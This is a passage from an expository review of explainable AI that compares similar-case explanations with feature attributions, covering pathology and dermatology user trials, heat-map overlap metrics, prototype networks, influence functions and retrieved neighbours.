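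The resulting tool, SMILY, lets a pathologist change what counts as similar in three ways. She can select a region of the image to search on, or mark some of the results as good examples and ask for more like them. She can also move a slider for a clinical concept, such as fused glands, which help distinguish two grades of prostate cancer. To build a slider, Cai and colleagues had pathologists label images that did or did not contain the concept. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to find the direction in the embedding that separated the two groups. About 20 labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set. Moving the slider shifts the search:

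new search point = image's embedding + slider setting × concept direction

The system then returns the cases nearest to the new point. In a test with four concepts, pathologists rated on a seven-point scale how strongly each concept appeared in the results. The average rose from 2.6 without the slider to 5.4 with it. However, the directions did not always isolate a single concept. Another pathologist, who saw the results without the concept's name, correctly named fused glands but also guessed three other concepts.

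Twelve pathologists then assessed six prostate images that had previously received conflicting diagnoses. Each used SMILY for three images and an ordinary list of similar images for the other three. On seven-point scales, they rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful (4.7, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary list) and SMILY as the more capable system (6.0, compared with 4.7). All twelve preferred SMILY. Their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate with it, but Cai and colleagues say that finding a small difference would take a full clinical trial.

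Both versions in this experiment showed similar cases, and the pathologists preferred the one that let them control what counted as similar. They often did so by naming features. They said marking examples was intuitive, while the sliders made them think about which components gave the image its appearance. For these experts, choosing good cases and deciding which features mattered were parts of the same task.

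### Comparing heat maps with experts' outlines

For feature attributions on images, researchers usually ask an expert to outline the important region and then measure how well the heat map overlaps with it. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, used two common scores:

- *Relevance mass accuracy* is the share of the map's total heat that falls inside the outline.
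- *Relevance rank accuracy* takes as many of the hottest pixels as the outline contains, and gives the share of them that fall inside it.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the expert outlines 10 of them. If 20 of the map's 50 units of heat fall inside the outline, the mass accuracy is 0.4. If 6 of the 10 hottest pixels are inside, the rank accuracy is 0.6. A map that spread its heat evenly would have a mass accuracy of 0.1, because the outline covers a tenth of the image. The same score is therefore more impressive for a small outline than for a large one.

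A model for distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle disorders, classified about 95 per cent of muscle scans correctly in cross-validation. A senior radiologist had outlined the affected areas in only five images. On these five, the best of the ten attribution methods averaged a mass accuracy of 0.30 and a rank accuracy of 0.39. The SHAP versions had mass accuracies between 0.04 and 0.18.

Seven other radiologists, with one to nine years of experience, then marked the same images. The table gives the mass accuracy of the best method's heat map against the senior radiologist's outline, and the lowest and highest values against the other seven:

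| Image | Senior radiologist | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.84 |

On image 5, the same map agreed closely with one radiologist and not at all with another. Image 5 was also the only one with a high score against the senior radiologist, so it accounts for much of the 0.30 average. All the highest scores come from comparisons with a single radiologist, who probably marked larger areas than the others. Less than half of what this radiologist marked was inside the senior radiologist's outlines, and a large outline includes more heat wherever the heat is.

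Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also scored the seven radiologists' marks against the senior radiologist's outlines. The heat map had a higher rank accuracy than five of the seven, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was better at finding the key areas. Rank accuracy depends on the hottest pixels, and a radiologist's mark has none because every pixel is either marked or not. One radiologist had a mass accuracy of 0.97 but a rank accuracy of only 0.25, which would happen if the radiologist had marked about a quarter of the affected area and hardly anything outside it. Such a low rank accuracy reflects cautious marking more than disagreement about where the disease is.

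Even a perfect overlap would not show that the map captured the radiologists' reasons. An outline marks where the disease is, which may differ from what convinced the person who drew it. One radiologist complained that the highlighted area should have been more symmetrical, which suggests that the radiologist was comparing the two sides of the body. An outline of diseased muscle would not record that comparison.

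The low overlap doesn't show that the model relied on the wrong parts of the scans either. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues tested the maps by blurring the highest-scoring parts first, then repeating the test with the lowest-scoring parts first. If a map is faithful, the first order should damage the prediction much more. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the order made no difference, the best map averaged 0.002 on the muscle scans. The map therefore contained almost no information about what the model was using, and the mismatch with the radiologists may come from the map alone.

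The radiologists mostly disliked the heat maps, calling them too broad and generic, and none agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it, despite its high accuracy. Because nobody trusted it, the study can't show whether radiologists trust a model more when its heat map overlaps more with their own marks.

### Do cases match experts better than features do?

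PathSearch's nDCG of 93.4 can't be compared directly with a heat map's overlap of 0.30 because they are on different scales. An uninformative map's overlap depends on the size of the outline, and an uninformative list's nDCG depends on how many of the available slides the pathologist considers relevant. If most of them are relevant, even an uninformative list can have a high nDCG.

The experts also did different tasks. PathSearch's pathologists rated slides that the system had already retrieved, whereas the radiologists marked the scans themselves and the researchers compared those marks with the map. Accepting a reasonable suggestion is easier than arriving at it independently. A pathologist might rate all five retrieved slides as relevant even if she would have chosen five others from the archive. Radiologists asked to rate a heat map from 0 to 3 might likewise judge it more favorably than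 its overlap score would imply, though the comments on the myopathy maps suggest that these radiologists would not have done so.

None of these studies compared similar cases and feature attributions against the same experts on the same images, so they can't show which matches expert reasoning better. They do suggest that how well either kind matches depends heavily on the system. The ordinary classifier's neighbours were worse than random examples for telling butterflies from moths, and the SHAP maps of muscle scans overlapped with the senior radiologist's outlines even less than the best map did.

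A closer match to what experts would pick may also have little to do with better decisions. In Liu and colleagues' X-ray experiment, people became much more accurate even though the retrieved cases barely moved closer to human similarity judgements. Pathologists using SMILY found cases that suited them better, but their diagnoses did not measurably improve.

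## Do people decide better with similar cases or with feature attributions?

To compare the two kinds of explanation fairly, researchers have to give both to similar people doing the same task. In the largest such trial with experts, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people to diagnose skin conditions from photographs with help from an AI system. They reported the results in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a preprint later published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

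A trial like this can show which explanation leads to better decisions, but not which one resembles the way physicians think, because an explanation can raise accuracy just by increasing trust in a good model.

### The trial with physicians

Each participant saw one of four displays:

- the model's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation
- the prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap
- the prediction with three similar images found by CBIR
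- the prediction with a short written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images

GPT-4V did not make the diagnosis. It received the other model's prediction, right or wrong, and wrote reasons for it.

Some participants diagnosed each photograph alone and then again with the AI's help. The others saw the AI's answer from the start and then reconsidered their diagnosis with the answer hidden. Four displays and two orders make eight groups, or about 19 physicians each if the groups were equal in size.

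The similar images all carried the diagnosis the model had predicted. If the model mistook Lyme disease for eczema, the physician would see three photographs of eczema. The display was therefore a rather one-sided form of similar-case explanation. It couldn't include the kind of counterexample HYPO looked for, or show what else an image could look like, which the SMILY pathologist wanted to know.

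The physicians, who had six years' experience on average, each saw 12 photographs. Most showed one of four conditions: eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or a rare skin lymphoma. The physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses without knowing the patient's age or history. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues chose the photographs so that the AI would be right about 79 per cent of the time.

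The table gives the average gain with each display in percentage points, after adjustment for differences between the physicians:

| Display | Gain in correct first diagnoses | 95% confidence interval | Gain in cases with the correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 25.8 | 16.8 to 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 21.6 | 12.7 to 30.5 | 48.8 |
| Similar cases | 21.0 | 11.2 to 30.7 | 43.8 |
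| Written explanation | 17.7 | 9.0 to 26.4 | 36.9 |

Physicians improved a great deal with every display, and the displays did not differ significantly in direct comparisons. Similar cases and heatmaps were only 0.6 points apart on first diagnoses, with a margin of about 13 points either way, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors. Similar cases could be much better or much worse than heatmaps for this task. The estimates are imprecise partly because only physicians who first worked alone have an unaided diagnosis to compare with, so each row is probably based on about 19 people.

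These figures come from the preprint. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a news report on the journal article, repeats the gains of 17.7 and 25.8 points and says the difference between them was not significant. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. That was true for first diagnoses, but clinicians performed best with heatmaps when any of the three diagnoses could count as correct, and neither ranking is reliable.

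The results suggest that most of the benefit came from the prediction. Physicians who saw only a diagnosis and a percentage improved about as much as those who could also compare the photograph with three from similar cases. A percentage does not resemble a physician's reasoning, so the 21-point gain with similar cases is not evidence that those cases resemble it.

### What happened when the AI was wrong

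Xu and colleagues also analyzed right and wrong predictions separately, because the averages could hide a difference in over-reliance. When the AI was right, physicians gained 4.8 points less with similar cases and 3.5 points less with heatmaps than with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, they did 3.9 points better with similar cases and 4.4 points better with heatmaps than with the prediction alone. None of these differences was significant, and the results for the two kinds of explanation were again very close.

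Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. It may have, but the physicians also had very few correct diagnoses to lose. Nineteen physicians who each saw two or three wrong predictions would have seen about 48 in total. If they were right 11.5 per cent of the time on those photographs too, the wrong predictions could have changed only five or six correct diagnoses.

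Accuracy also misses some over-reliance. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is ringworm, the AI predicts eczema, and the patient has Lyme disease. If she changes her answer to eczema, she has followed a wrong prediction, but her accuracy doesn't change.

Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Participants were classed as "deferential" if they gave no correct answers when the AI was wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. But a student who ignored the AI and didn't know the answers would also count as deferential, so part of the gap may reflect differences in knowledge of skin disease rather than in willingness to disagree with the AI.

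One analysis did find a large difference between similar cases and heatmaps. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. In the supplementary table, physicians with heatmaps were 55 points ahead of those with similar cases (confidence interval 24 to 87) when the explanations were highly rated and the predictions were right. But according to the accompanying text, the heatmap group did worse. The result can't count for either side until this contradiction is resolved.

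Explanations may also have affected physicians' confidence, which rose by 2.8 points with heatmaps (statistically significant) and by 2.4 points with similar cases (not significant). These increases are too close to conclude that only heatmaps made physicians more confident. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they read written explanations, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two, compared with 0.08 without the AI.

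Whether physicians worked alone first made no detectable difference to their final accuracy. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI news article, Xu says that physicians became particularly deferential when they saw a written explanation first. In the preprint, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher in that group than among those who worked alone first, but after adjustment the difference was 12 points and no longer significant. The adjusted differences for similar cases (9 points) and heatmaps (10 points) were also not significant.

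### The same explanations for lay people

Lay participants had an easier task, with only two possible answers, melanoma or a harmless mole. They were right 69.7 per cent of the time without the AI and 75.8 per cent with it. Almost all the improvement was on harmless moles. Their accuracy on melanomas, where a mistake is more dangerous, rose by half a percentage point, which was not significant.

The AI was right on exactly 10 of each person's 12 photographs. The table shows how lay people's accuracy changed, in percentage points:

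| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Similar cases raised overall accuracy slightly more than heatmaps did, but lowered it more when the AI was wrong. Lay people seem to have followed the AI a little more often when they saw similar cases, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Written explanations showed the same pattern more strongly, and were the only display that widened the accuracy gap between right and wrong predictions significantly more than the prediction alone did.

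The overall column depends on how often the AI was right. For similar cases, it comes from

(10/12) × 10.9 − (2/12) × 17.0 = 6.3

If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted to it in the same way, similar cases would have lowered accuracy by 3.1 points and heatmaps by 2.9, compared with no AI. Heatmaps would then have come out ahead, though the gap is too small to mean much. The small advantage of similar cases in this trial therefore reflects the accuracy of the model more than the value of comparing moles.

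Explanation quality mattered less than one might hope. When the AI was right but the dermatologists had rated the explanation poorly, lay people still gained about 9 points more from written explanations than from similar cases, and about 11 more than from heatmaps. This suggests that people weren't checking the AI's answer against the explanation, since poor explanations should then have made them more doubtful.

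### Similar cases instead of a prediction

An earlier and larger trial with doctors gave a clearer result, but it did not test feature attributions. In *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues had 302 people from 41 countries diagnose pigmented skin lesions. They included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. Participants chose among seven diagnoses, first without help and then with one of several kinds of support. Nearly everyone used every kind, which makes the comparison far more sensitive than one between groups of 19.

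Showing people the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses raised their accuracy from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent. Accuracy did not improve when they were shown similar images with known diagnoses, found by content-based image retrieval (CBIR). People spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the probabilities, and they enlarged fewer and fewer of the retrieved images as the test went on.

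Dermatologists lost interest in the similar images, which is surprising if they naturally diagnose by comparing cases. But the images appeared in place of a prediction, so the doctors had to work out the diagnosis from them, while the probabilities practically gave them the answer. Xu and colleagues showed similar images alongside a prediction, which probably explains why doctors improved so much with similar cases in that later trial and not at all in this one. The result also gives no reason to prefer heatmaps, because a probability is not a feature attribution.

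Tschandl and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of presenting cases might have worked better. In the PathSearch study, for instance, pathologists graded liver cancer much more accurately with retrieved slides, although they had seen every slide before.

Tschandl and colleagues then tested the effect of wrong AI advice by altering the probabilities shown to 155 participants so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest one. A median gain of 9.5 points became a median loss of 6.3, and doctors at every level of experience were susceptible. These doctors started with many more correct diagnoses than the physicians in the later trial, so harm from wrong advice was easier to detect. The result makes it less likely that expertise alone protected the physicians in the later trial. It doesn't show whether similar cases or heatmaps would have reduced the harm, since the doctors saw neither.

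Grad-CAM did help Tschandl and colleagues outside the main comparison. They used it to find that the network gave more weight to the skin around the lesion when it predicted actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by long exposure to the sun. The skin around these patches is always sun-damaged, but people tend to look only at the lesion. The researchers taught medical students to check the surrounding skin, and the students' accuracy on this condition rose from 32.5 to 47.3 per cent.

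The heatmaps helped here because they did not match where people looked. This is a different way to use an explanation, since the students learned a general lesson from many heatmaps and didn't need one for each new patient.

Explanations can also improve experts' decisions on individual patients. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 82.7 per cent when they saw explanations, compared with 79.9 per cent when they saw only the AI's predictions. This comparison doesn't show whether similar cases would have helped more.

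### Smaller trials with experts

The best result for similar cases among experts comes from *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024), which tested a system that judges how well stroke survivors perform rehabilitation exercises. Health professionals made more right decisions and fewer wrong ones when they explored similar cases from the training data before starting to make decisions with the AI than when they had only feature-based explanations while deciding.

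However, exploring the cases also gave people extra practice with the system, which may have taught them when the AI tends to fail. An equally long introduction using feature scores might have taught them the same thing. The comparison changed both the kind of explanation and when people saw it.

Du and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of explanation more directly among healthcare practitioners, using a system that predicts diabetes in pregnancy. They measured how far practitioners followed the system's advice. That measure alone can't show whether practitioners made better decisions or relied on the system too much.

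In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) tested similar-case explanations that were closer to a legal argument. Sixteen orthopaedists checked X-rays for fractured vertebrae and made a first diagnosis on their own. The AI then showed them similar cases for each answer, fracture and no fracture, without recommending either. Their accuracy did not improve notably, but their confidence rose, and the less experienced doctors in particular found the cases helpful.

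This design avoids showing only cases that agree with the prediction, but it also omits the prediction itself, which seems to have produced most of the benefit in the dermatology trials. The trial had sixteen doctors and no group that saw feature attributions, so it can't show whether balanced cases are better than heatmaps. It does show that giving experts cases on both sides is not enough to produce a large gain.

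Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested radiologists on X-rays of collapsed lungs in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*. Their explanations combined selected example X-rays with heatmaps. The radiologists could predict the AI's diagnoses, and they were more willing to approve the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. The lay people in the dermatology trial did not discriminate in this way. But since the radiologists saw examples and heatmaps together, either could have been responsible for the results.

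### Why studies with lay people disagree

Researchers have run more direct comparisons with people who have no special training, but the results conflict. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people, none recruited for expertise in the subjects, to think aloud while working with an AI to predict whether someone had a high income and to predict someone's occupation from a short biography.

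Feature-based explanations did not improve participants' decisions and made them rely more on the AI when it was wrong. Example-based explanations did improve their decisions, and participants working with the AI were more accurate than either alone. Lai and colleagues had hoped for this result.

Wang and Yin (2021) got a less favourable result in *Are Explanations Helpful?* They compared several kinds of explanation, including feature scores and nearest neighbours, on two prediction tasks. One was predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, which most people have some ideas about, and the other was predicting the type of forest on a piece of land from its physical measurements. They checked whether each explanation helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right. On the reoffending task, scores showing how much each feature contributed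 met more of these criteria than the other explanations. On the forest task, many explanations met none of them.

With images, the evidence leans towards similar cases. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an AI had labelled photographs correctly. Feature-attribution heatmaps were no more effective than showing the most similar training images. On photographs of dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart, people who used heatmaps were less accurate than the AI alone.

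The table brings together the trials in which people used both kinds of explanation separately:

| Trial | Participants | Material | Similar cases compared with attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 153 physicians | skin photographs | no detectable difference |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | photographs of moles | no detectable difference |
| Lee and colleagues | health professionals | rehabilitation exercises | better, but with extra practice |
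| Chen and colleagues | 26 lay people | personal data and biographies | better |
| Wang and Yin | lay people | tables of measurements and personal data | worse on the familiar task |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 320 lay people | everyday objects and dogs | at least as good |

Whether the cases are images or tables may explain part of the disagreement. Most people can see at a glance that the dogs in two photographs have different ears. Comparing two defendants in a table is harder because the reader needs to know how much weight each feature carries, which feature scores show and a list of similar cases does not.

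But Chen and colleagues' income task also used personal data in a table, and examples still did better. An important difference may be that their examples showed the true answer together with the model's prediction, so people could see where the model had failed on similar cases. The dermatology trial showed only images that matched the prediction.

Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of ordinary patients, who make up four fifths of the total, but on only 20 per cent of unusual ones. Overall it is right in

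0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80 per cent of cases.

A doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time on both kinds of patient will reach 80 per cent if she always follows the model. Now suppose the screen shows that the model was wrong about most of the past patients who resemble the present one. She can use her own judgement for the unusual patients and follow the model for the rest:

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent.

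If the screen shows only past patients whose diagnosis agrees with the prediction, the unusual patients will look as straightforward as the ordinary ones. She will then have no reason to stop following the model, and will stay at 80 per cent.

In this example, the doctor improves because she learns that the model is often wrong about patients like this one, not because she reasons from cases. A warning would have the same effect without showing her any cases. The examples in Chen and colleagues' study may likewise have helped by revealing something about the model's errors. That would be a good reason to show examples, but it would not support the claim that cases match human reasoning.

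The studies also measured different things. Chen and colleagues measured the quality of people's decisions, while Wang and Yin measured understanding and trust. An explanation could help someone understand which features a model uses without helping them decide when to overrule it. Thinking aloud may also have mattered, since people who have to talk through every decision probably examine the examples more carefully than people working quickly online. Without that requirement, people may pay less attention to the examples over time, like the doctors who gradually stopped enlarging similar images.

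Finally, people need some knowledge to check an explanation against. Wang and Yin's participants could at least consider whether a defendant's record deserved the weight the model gave it. Few of them would have known whether the height of a hillside makes spruce more likely than pine. Experts have much more of this knowledge, which should make either kind of explanation more useful to them. They also remember cases of their own. A dermatologist who has seen hundreds of melanomas may gain little from three more, whereas a lay person may never have seen one before.

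## Do similar cases show how the model reached its answer?

One way to check whether a past patient's case helped produce a prediction is to ask whether deleting that patient's file would change the prediction. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, such as the oncology model that takes a vote among seven training cases, the prediction could change immediately. An ordinary neural network would make the same prediction even if the hospital deleted every file, because it computes its output using only its trained weights.

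Other methods fall between these extremes:

| Method | Part the cases play in the prediction | What the list of cases leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | their outcomes decide it | why the distance gives each feature the weight it does |
| Prototype network | similarity to them feeds the score | why the network treats two images as similar |
| Representer points | their contributions add up to the score | how the cases shaped the embedding |
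| Influence functions | they helped to shape the weights during training | what the trained model does with a new input |
| Neighbours retrieved afterwards | possibly none | the computation itself |

### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed a network that has to compare each new image with pieces of old ones. They called it the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, and trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. It stores ten prototypes for each species, such as a head or a wing, and classifies a photograph in four steps:

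1. It converts the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches, each with its own embedding.
2. It measures the distance between every patch and every prototype.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the score of the closest patch.
4. It multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

The score for one prototype is

score = log [ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

where d is the distance between the prototype and the closest patch, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when d is zero. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 for its resemblance to a prototype of that species' head and 4.4 for its resemblance to a wing.

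During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so the user can see each prototype as part of a real bird photograph. ProtoPNet was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary networks it was built from, by at most 3.5 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues wanted a form of explanation that "agrees with the way humans describe their own thinking", and they compare it with how ornithologists and physicians explain difficult images. That comparison is with the reasons experts give, which may differ from what causes their judgements. But the network uses the similarity scores to reach its answer, so its explanations are more faithful than a list of cases retrieved afterwards.

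The scores don't explain why two patches are close together in the embedding. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the reason can be one no viewer would guess. They trained three ProtoPNets and altered photographs of birds with noise too faint for people to notice. Before the change, one network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. Afterward, it matched the prototype to the bird's stomach instead, with a very high score. The networks still named the right species.

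That noise was designed to fool the network, so it may never occur by accident. In a more realistic experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. The networks then found strong similarities between prototypes and compressed test photographs of these species. On the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to people, the similarity scores dropped sharply and the networks were less accurate. The networks had evidently learned to use traces of the compression, but the explanation showed only two similar-looking parts of birds.

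A hospital could have the same problem if most of its cancer scans came from one machine. A radiologist would see two similar shadows and have no reason to suspect that the match depended on the machine. The error would also be harder to spot than a head matched to a stomach. Hoffmann and colleagues do not reject prototype networks, and they found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

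### When two predictions share one explanation

ProtoPNet computes a score for every prototype but usually shows only the highest few. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, demonstrate the problem with a small invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes:

| | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal crest | Emperor total | Royal total |
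|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for emperor | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Weight for royal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | | |
| Scores for image 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 47 | 115 |
| Scores for image 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 137 | 115 |

The network classifies image 1 as a royal penguin and image 2 as an emperor penguin. If the display shows only the highest score, both images get the same explanation, a strong match to a royal penguin's beak. For image 2, this explanation points to the wrong species.

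The remedy is to keep adding prototypes until the scores on display guarantee the prediction. For image 1, the royal beak is not enough. The hidden scores could each be anything from 0 to 8, and if all the hidden prototypes that favour the emperor scored 8, the emperor would win by 216 to 120. The program therefore adds the next highest score, the 3 for the emperor neck patch. Now no hidden score can exceed 3, so the worst case is

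emperor: 10 × 3 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 3 = 81

royal: 5 × 3 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 0 = 95

The model still predicts royal penguin even then, so these two scores are sufficient for the prediction. Soria and colleagues call such a set of scores an *abductive latent explanation*. It is also more informative, because it includes a piece of evidence against the prediction.

With real networks, the explanations become very long. A correct prediction needed an average of 217 prototypes for photographs of birds, 12 for photographs of cars and 9 for handwritten digits. Wrong predictions needed more, with an average of 141 for cars, so a long explanation may be a useful sign that the prediction is wrong. Soria and colleagues accept that people can't use explanations this long. They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations, which show about ten prototypes, are misleading.

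That conclusion may be too strong. Their method requires the prediction to hold for every combination of hidden scores within the limits, including combinations that no photograph could produce. A shorter explanation can therefore fail the test even if every real image that shares it gets the same prediction. But the result undermines the idea that showing a user ten matching parts of a bird shows them the model's reasoning.

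### Which past cases shaped the model?

The weights of a network without prototypes still depend on its training cases. The direct way to measure how much one case affected a prediction is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes, but doing this for every case would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the change without retraining.

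The method uses the model's *loss*, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Removing a training case z changes the loss on a new case t by approximately

(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where n is the number of training cases. The term ∇L(z) records how the loss on z would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, and ∇L(t) does the same for t. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the other training cases resist such a change. If the result is positive, the prediction for t would get worse without z, so z was helpful.

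Suppose a simple model predicts that every patient will stay in hospital for 5 days, the average of ten past stays. One of those patients stayed for 14 days. Influence functions estimate that removing this patient would lower the prediction by 0.9 days, a tenth of the difference between 14 and 5. Actually removing the patient lowers the prediction by 1 day, to 4, so the estimate is slightly too small.

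A patient with an unusually long stay has more influence on the model than any typical patient. Koh and Liang found that in logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, cases the model fits badly also have more influence. They trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found many 7s in the training data that made it less likely to classify another 7 correctly. A list of nearest neighbours would miss these harmful examples. Doctors may also recognise few of the cases in a list of influential ones as similar.

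The estimates were close to the results of retraining a simple model that recognises handwritten digits. The mathematics assumes that training has found the single best set of weights, which is generally untrue of deep networks, although Koh and Liang report that the estimates remain useful. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the estimates may also be poor for groups of cases. This matters in a hospital, where fifty similar patients from one ward may together shape a prediction that would hardly change if any one of them were removed from the training data.

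Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to write a network's score as a sum over its training cases:

score = Σ αᵢ × (fᵢ · fₜ)

Here fᵢ is the embedding of training case *i* and fₜ is that of the new case. The dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results, which measures their similarity. The weight αᵢ is large if the network's output for case *i* was still far from its label at the end of training. A case can count for or against a prediction. When a network mistook an antelope for a deer, the cases that counted most against "antelope" included photographs of antelopes with other animals, which someone had labelled with the other animal's name. Yeh and colleagues could therefore trace the mistake to the training data.

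The sum is exact only if training has converged and includes a penalty on large weights in the last layer. For a network trained differently, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to reproduce the original network's outputs, which it did almost perfectly in one test. However, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes, the method considers only the final layer's input, whereas influence functions use the whole model. It ignores how the training cases shaped that input. The sum also runs over the entire training set, so the five cases that fit on a screen may account for very little of the score.

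### Neighbours retrieved afterwards

In most similar-case explanations of neural networks, the network makes its prediction and a separate program then looks for nearby cases. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested 14 ways of choosing those cases, using images, texts and tables.

The first test checked whether the choice of similar cases depends on the model at all. It ranked the training cases by similarity to a new case, first with a trained network and then with one with random weights. If the two rankings are much alike, the list of cases can't reveal much about what the trained network learned.

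Two further tests measured plausibility. One checked whether the most similar case had the class that the model had predicted. For the other, the researchers merged the classes at random into two large groups, trained a model to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the nearest case to a cat, for example, was still a cat. The table shows the average success rates for five of the methods:

| How the program measures similarity | Depends on the model | Same class as predicted | Same original class after merging |
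|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | no | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Angle between embeddings from all layers | not on every dataset | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence function | yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Angle between gradients | yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

After merging, raw inputs did about as well as the last hidden layer, although they contain no information about the model. A program can therefore find reasonable-looking cases that don't reflect the network it is meant to explain. Influence functions did depend on the model, but they repeatedly selected the same few unusual training cases, whatever the new case was.

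Hanawa and colleagues recommend the angle between gradients, which did best on both plausibility tests. Its score of 99.6 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the method uses the predicted class to find the cases. For a new case, the program calculates the gradient as if the prediction were the correct label. Hanawa and colleagues show that in a simple linear model, the similarity is then the similarity of the inputs multiplied by the similarity of the errors on each label. With only two classes, the similarity of the errors is +1 for cases with the predicted label and −1 for the rest. If the inputs are at all alike, a case with the other label therefore can't rank above one with the predicted label.

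Some systems search only among cases with the predicted label, as the one in the trial with 153 physicians did. Suppose the ten patients most similar to a new one include eight with benign lumps and two with malignant ones, but the model predicts "malignant". The system leaves out the eight benign cases and shows the two malignant ones, perhaps with a third, less similar malignant case. If the model had predicted "benign" for the same patient, the system would have shown only benign cases.

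When the program lists only past cases with the diagnosis it predicted, their labels always match the prediction, so they give the doctor no information about whether it is right. The images can still give her reason to doubt it, for example if three photographs of eczema look nothing like the patient's rash. But unless she knows that the program left out cases with other diagnoses, she may mistake three matching labels for three independent pieces of evidence.

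Hanawa and colleagues argue that a case with a different label would make an explanation seem illogical, and that users might then ignore a model that is correct. This is a real drawback, but if the model wrongly predicts "malignant", a doctor needs evidence such as eight benign neighbours.

### Adjusting past cases as appraisers do

Property appraisers don't stop at finding similar houses. They take the price of a comparable sale and adjust it for each difference from the house they are valuing. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, built an explanation that does the same, using the AI model to work out the adjustments. In an example from their interface, the house on file sold for $600,000:

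| Change to the house on file | Adjustment | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
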